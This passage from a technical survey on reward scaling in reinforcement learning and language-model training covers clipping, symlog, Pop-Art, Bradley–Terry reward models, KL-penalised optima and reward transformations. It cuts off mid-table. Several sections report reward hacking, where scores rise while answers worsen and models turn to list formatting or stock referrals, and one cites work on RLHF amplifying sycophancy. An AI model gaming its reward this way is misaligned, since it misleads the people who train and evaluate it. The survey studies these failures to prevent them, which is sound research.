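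Schaul and colleagues note that clipping rewards makes some games, such as Bowling and Skiing, impossible to solve. Clipping still gave the best overall results of the scaling methods they compared, because collecting many rewards of any size is a good strategy in many Atari games. In Ms. Pac-Man, an agent trained on clipped rewards could get a higher true score than one trained on the true rewards.

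Other methods compress large numbers without making them equal. Pohlen and colleagues (2018) used a square-root function, which Schaul and colleagues tested in the form

h(x) = sign(x) × (√(|x| + 1) − 1).

DreamerV3, an agent that learned many different tasks with one set of settings, uses a logarithmic function called symlog:

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1).

| x | Clipped | h(x) | symlog(x) |
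|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.32 | 2.40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 30.6 | 6.91 |

Both functions are strictly increasing and have inverses. The square-root method applies h to the estimated value, not to each reward. To update an estimate, it converts the next state's value back to the original scale, adds the reward there, and compresses the total:

new target = h(r + γ × h⁻¹(value of the next state)).

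Rewards therefore add up correctly. The route with rewards of 3 and 3 still ranks above the route with 5 and 0, because h(6) is greater than h(5).

Random outcomes still bias the value estimate, because the network learns the average of the compressed values. For the even chance of 0 or 10, the average of h is 1.16, which converts back to 3.66. The agent would wrongly prefer a sure 4 to a gamble that averages 5. With symlog and a squared error, the gamble's estimated value is only 2.32. The bias matters less in PPO, where the critic mainly supplies a baseline and doesn't choose the action.

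The DreamerV3 paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), describes a loss that avoids this problem. The critic predicts probabilities for a set of values that are spaced further apart as they get larger. Its estimate is the average of those values on the original scale, weighted by their probabilities. If the probabilities are right, its estimate for the gamble is about 5.

### Normalisation that follows the data

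*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) introduced Pop-Art, which keeps a running mean μ and scale σ of the critic's targets and trains the network on (target − μ)/σ. Whenever μ and σ change, Pop-Art adjusts the network's last layer so that the output on the original scale stays the same. For example, if μ goes from 0 to 100 and σ from 1 to 50, the normalised output for a state with a value of 5 changes from 5 to (5 − 100)/50 = −1.9, which still converts back to 5.

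Each conversion is a positive affine transformation of the critic's whole output, so it changes neither the order of the actions nor the optimal policy. But Pop-Art can react too quickly. In Asterix, the score returns to zero when it reaches a million, so the agent receives a reward of −1,000,000. Schaul and colleagues found that this repeatedly made Pop-Art's scale jump and the agent's performance collapse. Implementations also limit σ. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) keeps it between 0.0001 and 1,000,000, so the normalisation works only within that range.

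Schaul and colleagues' method divides the critic's errors by a scale calculated from all the rewards and returns so far. It made little difference for an agent with one value estimate, probably because the Adam optimizer already compensated for the scale. It helped greatly when one network learned ten value estimates, one for each combination of five discount factors with clipped or unclipped rewards. Without it, the estimates with the largest errors dominated the updates to the network's shared layers.

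PPO implementations often divide rewards by a running standard deviation of the return. At any one moment this is a positive scaling, so it doesn't change the optimal policy, but the scale drifts as the policy improves. A reward of 1 becomes 10 when the standard deviation is 0.1, and 0.5 once it has risen to 2. The critic then has to relearn its estimates even when the unscaled values are the same. *K-Score* (2026) identifies this drift as a weakness of running statistics and proposes a Kalman filter, which tracks a changing quantity through noisy measurements.

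When rewards are rare, the standard deviation of the returns can be tiny, and dividing by it magnifies noise. DreamerV3 therefore divides returns by the gap between their 5th and 95th percentiles, but only when that gap is above 1. It doesn't scale up returns with a smaller gap, so it doesn't correct for rewards that are too small.

### Experiments on reward scale

Henderson and colleagues found in 2018 that rescaling rewards could change results greatly and that the effect varied by task. In 2020, Engstrom and colleagues examined how much of PPO's advantage over an earlier method came from implementation details.

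In *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023) added DreamerV3's techniques, including symlog and percentile scaling, to PPO. They tested it on 57 Atari games, where the highest possible scores range from 10 points to 89 million, and on 35 simulated control tasks with returns between 0 and 1,000. On Atari without reward clipping, PPO with the full set of techniques performed almost as well as PPO with clipping alone, and symlog contributed by far the most. When rewards were clipped, the techniques made little difference. On the control tasks, where the rewards already had a sensible scale, PPO did worse with them.

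*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tests this more directly by multiplying the rewards in Catch, a simple game, by three constants. It compares an actor-critic agent called A2C with and without Pop-Art, using 12 runs for each setting.

| Reward multiplied by | A2C | A2C with Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

Multiplying the reward by 0.001, 1 or 1,000 leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but A2C learned the game only at the original scale. Adding Pop-Art let it learn at 1,000 but not at 0.001, where A2C played about as well as chance with or without Pop-Art.

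The effect also depends on the algorithm. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), agents learned to adjust a setting of an evolutionary search program while it ran. On problems of size 100, rescaling the reward raised a Q-learning agent's rate of finding good policies from 0.05 to 0.29, but it barely helped PPO. The Q-learning agent's best policies came early in training, and its later ones were much less consistent.

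Language-model training can be just as sensitive. *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026) describes training a model to write programs that solve optimisation problems, using a reward made up of several terms. Changing how one term was normalised cut the average pass rate from 97.8% to 70.4%. The three runs with the new normalisation scored 57.5%, 55.2% and 98.5%, so one did as well as before. The change altered the balance between the terms as well as the overall scale, so the optimal policy may have changed too.

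## What human comparisons reveal about a reward's scale

In language-model training, the reward often comes from a reward model, a network that learns from human judgements how to score answers. Labellers usually say only which of two answers to the same prompt is better, but the network's scores differ by specific amounts. Those amounts depend on how often labellers disagree or make mistakes, and on the formula the engineer assumes to relate disagreement and mistakes to differences in score.

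### Training on pairs of answers

The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians first used to rank competitors such as sports teams. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂,

P(first preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 4 gives 98%.

Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising −log σ(r₊ − r₋), where r₊ is the score of the preferred answer and r₋ the score of the other. Each comparison pushes r₊ up and r₋ down in proportion to the model's probability for the opposite choice. If labellers prefer one answer 88% of the time, the opposing pushes cancel out when that answer scores about 2 points higher than the other.

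### Scores for different prompts

The formula contains only the difference between two scores. For a prompt x, an engineer could add any amount C(x) to the scores of all its answers, and the probabilities would stay the same:

(r₁ + C(x)) − (r₂ + C(x)) = r₁ − r₂.

If a poem scores 7 and an answer to a physics question scores 3, the comparisons are no evidence that the poem is better. The network has some C(x) for every prompt, but its value comes from the network's design and training, not from the labellers' choices.

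These shifts don't change the best answer to any prompt, because the policy doesn't choose the prompt. They do matter if someone applies a curved function to the scores, as Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. The logarithms of the scores 1 and 2 differ by 0.69. Scores of 11 and 12 fit the same comparisons equally well, but their logarithms differ by only 0.09. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by first subtracting the score of a reference answer to the same prompt.

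Comparing answers to different prompts would remove most of this freedom. If such comparisons link all the prompts, only one constant for the whole model remains arbitrary. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, tried this with 40,000 simulated comparisons and got better reward models, especially when the two answers to each prompt were of similar quality. But the test only involved choosing among answers to a single prompt, and another reward model supplied the labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether people could consistently compare a poem with a physics answer.

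### Where the scale comes from

Within a prompt, the size of a gap comes from how reliably labellers choose the better answer. Rearranging the Bradley–Terry formula gives

r₁ − r₂ = log(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the share of labellers who prefer the first answer. The table applies the formula to three scorings of a poor, a fair and a good answer that all rank them the same way.

| Scoring | Scores | Fair beats poor | Good beats fair |
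|---|---|---|---|
| r | −2, 1, 4 | 95% | 95% |
| r³ | −8, 1, 64 | 99.99% | almost 100% |
| log(r + 3) | 0, 1.39, 1.95 | 80% | 64% |

With enough repeated comparisons, an engineer could tell these scorings apart. The error rate therefore carries cardinal information.

The labellers' errors also set the unit of the scale. Suppose a labeller prefers the first answer with probability σ(β(r₁ − r₂)), where a larger β means a more careful labeller. Doubling β has the same effect on the data as doubling every reward, so the comparisons determine only the product of β and the rewards. If the engineer fits the formula without β, careful labellers produce a reward model with larger gaps between answers than careless labellers do, even if both groups value the answers identically.

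A large gap can also reflect a small improvement. If two answers differ only by an obvious typo, nearly everyone will prefer the one without it. If 99.9% do, the gap is 6.9, although the improvement is trivial. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about answers that are already good. An answer that beats a good reference answer 99.9% of the time scores 2.3 points above one that beats it 99% of the time, though a person might see little difference between them.

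Measuring these rates directly takes a lot of data. Sun and colleagues cite a public contest between 130 language models in which each model took part in more than 26,000 comparisons on average. In reward-model training, each answer typically appears in only one comparison. The network has to estimate the rate for a pair from people's choices on similar pairs, so the gaps between rewards depend on how well it generalises.

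### Comparisons without errors

If labellers never make mistakes, the better answer wins every time, whether its reward is higher by 0.1 or by 100. Any strictly increasing function of the reward then produces the same data. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to this data has no finite solution, because widening every gap always makes the recorded choices more probable, so the final scale depends on when training stops or on any penalty for large scores.

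Skalse and colleagues proved versions of these results for tasks with several steps. They assumed unlimited data and a labeller who compares stretches of behaviour by their return, with Bradley–Terry noise and a known β.

- If the labeller compares possible stretches of any length (Theorem 3.8), the data determine the reward of every step that can occur. Not even a constant is free, because one of the comparisons is between a single step and an empty stretch, whose return is 0.
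- If the labeller compares only complete episodes from possible starting states (Theorem 3.9), two kinds of change remain undetectable: potential-based shaping with equal potentials in all starting states, and changes to steps that the system can never reach.
- If the labeller compares stretches of any length without errors (Theorem 3.10), positive scaling is always undetectable. In some environments, so is every change that meets the earlier condition of being increasing and mapping 0 to 0.

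The freedom in the last case varies because comparing sums of rewards can give information about the gaps between rewards. Suppose γ is 0.9, one stretch has two rewards of 1, and another has a single reward of 3. The returns are 1.9 and 3. A function that leaves 1 unchanged and lowers 3 to 1.5 would make the returns 1.9 and 1.5, reversing their order, so an error-free comparison of the two stretches rules it out. When a language model gets one reward for a whole answer, there are no such sums to compare.

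Noisy comparisons are therefore more informative than perfect ones, given enough of them. Skalse and colleagues conclude that error-free comparisons are not enough to find the optimal policy in stochastic environments. In the earlier choice between a sure 4 and an even chance of 0 or 10, error-free comparisons of the outcomes show only that 10 beats 4 and 4 beats 0. With noisy comparisons, 10 would beat 4 in 99.8% of cases and 4 would beat 0 in 98.2%. Those rates imply gaps of 6 and 4, so the gamble is the better choice.

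### If the noise has a different shape

All of this cardinal information depends on the assumed formula. Sun and colleagues trace the Bradley–Terry model to the assumption that the difference between a labeller's errors on two answers follows a logistic distribution. A normal distribution is just as natural and gives Thurstone's older model (1927), in which the probability that the labeller prefers the first answer is Φ(r₁ − r₂), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

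Suppose Thurstone's model is right, but an engineer uses the Bradley–Terry formula to work out how far each answer is ahead of the worst one.

| True lead | Share who prefer it | Lead by Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 1.67 |
| 1.1 | 86.4% | 1.85 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 3.76 |

The estimated reward puts the leads in the right order, but it makes a lead of 2 worth 2.25 times as much as a lead of 1, instead of twice as much. This error is enough to change a decision. Under the true reward, a sure lead of 1.1 is better than an even chance of 0 or 2, which averages 1. Under the estimated reward, the gamble averages 1.88 and the sure lead is worth 1.85, so a system that maximises the estimated reward would gamble.

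A simulation in *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) found this kind of bias. With normal noise, the Bradley–Terry estimate of one competitor's score was off by more than 0.16 on average, while a method that didn't assume a noise distribution had almost no bias. When the noise was logistic, Bradley–Terry was usually more accurate. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, applies a similar approach to language models, training the policy without assuming a formula linking rewards to choices.

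The reward gap inferred from a comparison is most sensitive to small errors when the preference is very one-sided. Raising a preference from 99.9% to 99.99% changes less than one choice in a thousand but widens the inferred gap from 6.9 to 9.2. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) proves that small errors in a model of human behaviour can, in contrived cases, cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. It also identifies reasonable conditions under which the reward error grows at most in proportion to the model error. These conditions matter because no realistic model of human behaviour will be exactly right, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) argues.

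### When order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model should aim for order consistency, which means ranking every pair of answers as the true reward does, and that it doesn't need the right gaps between rewards. This requires much less of the labellers, whose chance of choosing the better answer may follow any curve that rises with the true gap, such as the logistic or normal curve. Sun and colleagues proved that a model that agrees closely enough with such labels will, with high probability, also mostly agree with the true order.

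In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. This requires only the order of the scores, so the order rule applies.

To test the idea, Sun and colleagues replaced the Bradley–Terry model with an ordinary classifier. It predicts from one answer alone whether that answer won its comparison, and the log-odds of winning serve as the reward. Across more than 12,000 runs with six language models and two datasets, the classifier generally selected better answers in best-of-500 sampling, but the Bradley–Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The simulated labellers' errors followed a logistic curve, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, so a wrong assumption about those errors doesn't explain the classifier's advantage.

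The paper also states that an increasing transformation "won't affect optimization results". This is true of best-of-N sampling, the only use the experiments tested, but not in general of policy gradients, where the size of each update depends on the gaps between rewards.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks correctly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed that accuracy can be a poor guide to how well a policy learns from the reward model, because it ignores the size of the gaps between scores. They propose also measuring reward variance, the variance of the scores across the answers that the current policy tends to give.

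Suppose a policy gives a fair answer half the time, a good one half the time and a terrible one almost never. One reward model scores the terrible, fair and good answers −1, 0 and 1, and another scores them −1, 0.98 and 1. Both have perfect accuracy and the same range, but nearly all of the second model's range lies between the fair answer and the terrible one, which the policy hardly ever gives. The variance of its scores under this policy is 0.0001, compared with 0.25 for the first. The gap between the two common answers is 50 times smaller, so with plain gradient steps the policy takes about 50 times as long to learn to prefer the good one.

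Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

The average is over the training prompts, and the variance is measured under the starting policy. Dividing the variance by 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's scores, and it assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

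They also proved that, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each answer, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow while training with an almost completely inaccurate one is fast. The inaccurate model gives a high score to one good answer and misranks nearly all the others. Variance also depends on the policy, so which of two reward models works better can change with the language model being trained.

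In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward and labelled the comparisons. The researchers trained five reward models on different mixtures of Pythia's own answers and answers from a public dataset. They made a sixth by changing the true reward so that it separated answers less but kept them in the same order. They then put all the rewards on a common scale. The table omits three of the mixtures.

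| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from Pythia's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Learned from the public dataset only | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a learned reward model worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the gains from learned reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse, because the policy exploited their errors.

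After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward. Accuracy on Pythia's answers had a correlation of −0.28, but the calculation covered only six reward models, and the only perfectly accurate one, the squeezed reward, also had the lowest variance. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. A further test with four public reward models showed that high variance isn't enough by itself. The model with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score, but not in true reward, because its accuracy was low.

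### Measuring the difference between two rewards

Accuracy at predicting comparisons stays the same under any increasing transformation of the reward, so it is too lenient a test when gaps matter. Subtracting one reward from another is too strict, because it shows a difference between a reward and its double. Training a policy on each reward and comparing behaviour takes a lot of computation and can miss errors. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks A first but C above B. The system correctly goes to A, but if A becomes unavailable, it goes to C instead of B.

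Their measure, EPIC, treats positive scaling and potential-based shaping as harmless. It first replaces each reward with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn at random. To see why this removes shaping, let M be the average potential of a random state. Shaping adds these amounts to the four terms:

(γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)) + γ(γM − Φ(s′)) − (γM − Φ(s)) − γ(γM − M) = 0.

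A constant added to every reward cancels too. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards and returns √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. The formula gives 0.20 when applied directly to the scores −2, 1 and 4 and their cubes, even though cubing preserves their order.

EPIC doesn't use the environment's transition probabilities, so a small distance limits the loss from optimising the wrong reward even in a new environment. But this also means it compares the rewards on steps that may be impossible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned reward can be inaccurate on steps unlike its training data, and proposes a measure called DARD that takes the environment into account.

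*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of measures that give a distance of 0 exactly when two rewards put all policies in the same order in a given environment. Unlike EPIC, these measures also ignore changes that move reward between an action's possible results without changing the average, as in the earlier example that replaced 10 and 0 with 5 and 5.

In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC measure correlated at 0.86 with the loss from optimising the wrong reward, compared with 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD. Estimates can be rough in larger environments. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90 when it should have been 0, though this was still the smallest of the four distances measured.

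All these measures need a true reward to compare against. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) presents the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which needs only a person's ranking of some episodes or lotteries over episodes. It compares that ranking with the one the reward gives. Without ties, it is the number of pairs ordered the same way in both rankings minus the number ordered oppositely, with the difference divided by the total number of pairs. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant never changes the coefficient, and shaping doesn't change it if the compared episodes start from the same state or the same distribution of states.

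In their example, a safe drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A lottery with a 90% chance of a safe drive and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, but a person would probably rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Changing the crash's return to −100 keeps the three certain outcomes in order but lowers the lottery's expected return to −1, which raises the coefficient to 1. Without the lottery, the coefficient would be 1 for both rewards.

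In one study, 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners picked the better of two reward functions 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. The ranking came from the task's performance measure, so the study didn't test how well the coefficient works with inconsistent human rankings.

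## Training with a penalty for departing from the starting model

The KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from the starting model, is standard in language-model training. It limits how far the model can exploit errors in a reward model, but it also makes the optimal policy depend on the gaps between rewards. This is true even for a single choice between outcomes that are certain, where the order of the rewards would be enough to determine the best choice without the penalty.

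### The objective and its solution

As before, π(y) and ρ(y) are the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model, also called the reference model, give to answer y. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/ρ(y)),

which is zero when the two models agree on every answer and positive otherwise. Training maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖ρ).

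*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that this objective is the same whether r comes from human preferences or an automatic check of correctness. Algorithms such as PPO and GRPO optimise it only approximately.

To solve it, define

π\*(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

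r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/ρ(y)) + β log Z.

Substituting this for r(y) in the objective cancels ρ and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is highest, at zero, only when π equals π\*. So π\* is the unique optimal policy. Always giving the best answer would be optimal without the penalty, but π\* gives some probability to every answer that the reference model can produce.

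### Which changes to the reward matter

Z cancels when we compare two answers a and b to the same prompt:

π\*(a)/π\*(b) = ρ(a)/ρ(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

Adding an amount to the reward that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the difference in reward between two responses to that prompt, or the trained model's odds of giving one rather than the other. The arbitrary shifts in reward models from one prompt to another are therefore harmless in this kind of training.

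Multiplying every reward by c has the same effect as dividing β by c. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability and their rewards differ by 1. With β = 1, the optimal odds in favor of the higher-reward answer are e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1. Multiplying the rewards by ten without changing β raises the odds to e¹⁰ to 1, or about 22,000 to 1.

The formula also lets us calculate every gap r(a) − r(b) from π\*, ρ and β, so any change to the reward that alters a gap also alters the optimal policy. A new β can undo the change only if all the gaps grew or shrank by the same factor. Every strictly increasing function meets that condition when the reward takes only two values, but most don't when it takes three. The table gives the optimal policy for a poor, a fair and a good answer that are equally likely under the reference model, with β = 3.

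| Scoring | Poor | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = −2, 1, 4 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% |
| 10r + 50 | almost 0 | 0.005% | 99.995% |
| r³ | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 100% |
| log(r + 3) | 22.2% | 35.3% | 42.5% |

Training on the original rewards makes the fair answer less common than it was, and training on their logarithms makes it more common.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a general formula for such shifts. Let g be any measurable feature of an answer, such as whether it flatters the user. At the optimum, the average of g has changed by

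Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z,

where the covariance is over the reference model's answers. The formula also explains why a reward with the right ranking is enough to improve on the starting model. If g is the true reward and the training reward is an increasing function of it, then g and exp(r/β) rise together, so their covariance can't be negative. Other features have no such protection, and a different increasing function can turn a rise into a fall.

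### Very small penalties

As β falls towards zero, the odds of the top-ranked answer over any lower-ranked one grow without limit. In the limit, only the top-ranked answer keeps any probability, and answers tied for the top share it in the proportions that the reference model gave them. The policy then again depends on the rewards only through their order.

How small β must be depends on the gaps between answers in reward and in probability under the reference model. If the reference model gives the second-best answer 1,000 times the probability of the best, and the best answer's reward is only 0.1 higher, the best answer becomes the more likely of the two only when β is below about 0.014.

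With right-or-wrong rewards, the best policy approaches the reference model restricted to correct answers as the penalty shrinks toward zero. A very small penalty therefore picks out one of the infinitely many policies that are always right, but a trained model may still end up with a different policy. Dymetman used β = 0.02 to train eight very simple policies, which choose each symbol based only on the previous one. Their outputs were valid 99.6% of the time but had little variety. Their average distance from the target distribution was 0.70, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap, although policies of this kind can get within 0.36. They can't match the target exactly, and KL(π‖π\*) penalizes wrong outputs heavily but penalizes leaving out some of the right ones only lightly.

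### Other forms of the penalty

Swapping the two models in the penalty, so that it becomes KL(ρ‖π), also amounts to transforming the reward. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that the resulting optimum is the one that the usual penalty would give with the reward

−β log(C − r),

where C is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This function is strictly increasing but curved. With β = 0.1, two equally likely answers and rewards of 0 and 1, the usual penalty gives odds of 22,000 to 1, while the swapped one gives about 20 to 1.

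β can also affect the treatment of uncertain rewards. If an answer might deserve any of several rewards, the objective above uses their mean. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives an optimistic alternative, β log E[exp(r/β)], which is the certainty equivalent for exponential utility with λ = 1/β. An even chance of 0 or 10 then counts as 7.2 when β is 5 and as 5.2 when β is 50. Rescaling the rewards without rescaling β would change how optimistic the system is.

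### Reward scale as a temperature

If the reference model gives every action the same probability, KL(π‖ρ) equals a constant minus the entropy of π. The penalty then has the same effect as the entropy bonus described earlier, with β as its weight.

Soft actor-critic, a popular method for training robots, gives such a bonus at every step, weighted by a number called the temperature. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, left the temperature out of their formulas because dividing the rewards by it has the same effect. They then varied the reward scale for a simulated four-legged robot. With small rewards, the policy became almost uniformly random and performed much worse. With large rewards, the robot learned quickly at first, but its policy then became nearly deterministic and got stuck in poor solutions because it explored too little. Reward scale was the only setting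 they had to tune for each task.

A follow-up, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), replaced the fixed temperature with a target for the policy's average entropy, a measure of its randomness. The algorithm raises or lowers the temperature until the policy meets the target. If all rewards become ten times larger, a temperature ten times higher restores the same policy, so the optimal policy no longer depends on the scale of the rewards.

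Skalse and colleagues proved that, in tasks with several steps and a fixed temperature, only two kinds of reward change are guaranteed to preserve the entropy-regularised policy (Theorem 3.3). These are potential-based shaping and moving reward between an action's possible results without changing the average. Positive scaling can change this policy, although it never affects an ordinary optimal policy. When a language model gives one answer and gets one reward, shaping reduces to a shift that depends only on the prompt, which matches the odds formula.

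### The log-sigmoid transformation

Different increasing functions lead to different optimal policies, so a developer has to choose a function. Wang and colleagues asked whether any choice is better than the others when the reward comes from a Bradley–Terry model.

They began with a goal for training: the model should write as the reference model would, given that the answer is good. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each answer should then be proportional to ρ(y) × P(good | y). An exponent of 1/β on the last factor controls the strength of the preference for good answers. Training with a reward u gives probabilities proportional to ρ(y) exp(u(y)/β), and the two expressions match when

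u(y) = log P(good | y).

They call an answer good if a labeller would prefer it to a chosen reference answer with reward r_ref. Under the Bradley–Terry model that probability is σ(r − r_ref), so

u = log σ(r − r_ref).

The slope of this function is 1 − σ(r − r_ref), the chance that the reference answer would win. It is nearly 1 for poor answers, one half for answers as good as the reference, and nearly 0 for very good answers. Training therefore gains most from improving poor answers.

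The two answers in the earlier example beat a good reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, the gap of 2.3 between their raw rewards multiplies the odds of the second answer over the first by 10, although the reward model probably can't reliably distinguish them. The transformed reward multiplies the odds by only 1.01.

If the reference level is too low, the reward flattens out while answers are still poor. If it is too high, nearly all answers fall on the straight part of the curve and the transformation has almost no effect. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues set the level using the rewards of variations of "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they used an estimate of the 85th percentile of rewards for the starting model's answers to each prompt.

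They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 for helpfulness and, separately, for harmlessness, with several values of β. At every distance from the starting model, training on the transformed reward gave higher win rates than training on the raw one. This held whether a larger PaLM 2 model or a larger reward model judged the answers. The larger reward model had learned from the same human comparisons as the one used in training, so it may share some of its errors. The transformation produced fewer answers with very low rewards and fewer with very high ones. It also reduced two easy ways of raising the reward, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional.

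Subtracting r_ref without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as the odds formula predicts for a shift that depends only on the prompt. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting r_ref made results worse, because a raw score of zero means something different for each prompt.

### Steeper penalties and bounded rewards

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, took their function from economics. The Inada conditions describe a person who values an extra unit of a good highly when it is scarce and hardly at all when it is plentiful. With the settings that worked best, the function is

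log(r + 1) for rewards above 0, and 2r for the rest.

The transformation turns rewards of −2, 1 and 4 into −4, 0.69 and 1.61. The researchers trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on the sum of an unchanged helpfulness reward and a transformed harmlessness reward. Excluding ties, an automatic judge rated this model more harmless than one trained on the sum of the original rewards in 75% of comparisons, and more helpful in 52%.

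The steep part of the function mattered more than the curved part. Removing the logarithm barely changed the results, while replacing 2r with r made harmlessness slightly worse and helpfulness much worse, because the model often avoided answering. But doubling the slope also gives harmlessness more weight against helpfulness, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the function's shape.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, argue that the reward should have both an upper and a lower limit. They average σ(r − r_ref) over several reference answers, so their reward always lies between 0 and 1. They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO and a KL coefficient of 0.005, and had DeepSeek-V3 compare its answers with the starting model's. The table gives length-adjusted win rates after one pass through the data. A model exactly as good as the starting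 one would score 50%.

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw reward | 0.1% |
| Minus running mean, divided by running standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% |
| Rescaled to 0–1 using running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| log σ(r − r_ref) | 47.6% |
| σ(r − r_ref) | 70.8% |

Training on the raw reward led to reward hacking, in which the reward model's scores kept rising while the answers got worse. The two rescaling methods are both, at any one moment, positive affine transformations of the raw reward, yet the model trained with one lost almost every comparison and the model trained with the other won two thirds of them. The full range of a set of rewards is usually several standard deviations wide, so dividing by the range gives smaller rewards than dividing by the standard deviation, which has the same effect as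 a larger β. Fu and colleagues also found that raising the KL coefficient on the raw reward from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's scores but improved the win rate. Part of the sigmoid's advantage over the raw reward therefore probably comes from its small scale, not its shape.

The poor result for the log-sigmoid may not conflict with Wang and colleagues' findings, because they tried many values of β and compared models at equal distances from the starting model. Well above the reference level, log σ and σ have almost the same slope, so the difference in their results in this experiment probably comes from low-scoring answers, where log σ has no lower limit, or from the different reference levels.

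Fu and colleagues attribute most of the sigmoid's benefit to its effect on the critic, which has trouble estimating returns when rewards are very large. Consistent with this, the benefit was smaller with GRPO, which has no critic. In further tests, the sigmoid prevented a decline or collapse in two Gemma models and a Llama model, but it made little difference for Qwen3-4B, which trained steadily on the raw reward. It also hardly improved the best model saved during a run. Its main advantage was making good performance last longer, so developers didn't have to stop training at exactly the right time.

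### Choosing a function of the preference probability

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) provides a framework that covers most of these choices. Let q be the probability that people prefer an answer to a comparison answer. In the paper's objective, ΨPO, the reward is the average of Ψ(q) over comparison answers, where Ψ is any function that never decreases. The KL penalty stays the same.

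If Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)) and the Bradley–Terry model holds, Ψ(q) is the difference between the two answers' rewards, so the objective has the same optimum as training on the raw reward. Wang and colleagues' reward corresponds to Ψ(q) = log q with a single comparison answer, and Fu and colleagues' reward corresponds to Ψ(q) = q. In both cases, a reward model supplies q. The next table shows the optimal odds of an answer against one that is exactly as good as the comparison answer, with β = 1 and equal reference probabilities.

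| Ψ(q) | q = 1% | q = 99% | q = 99.9% |
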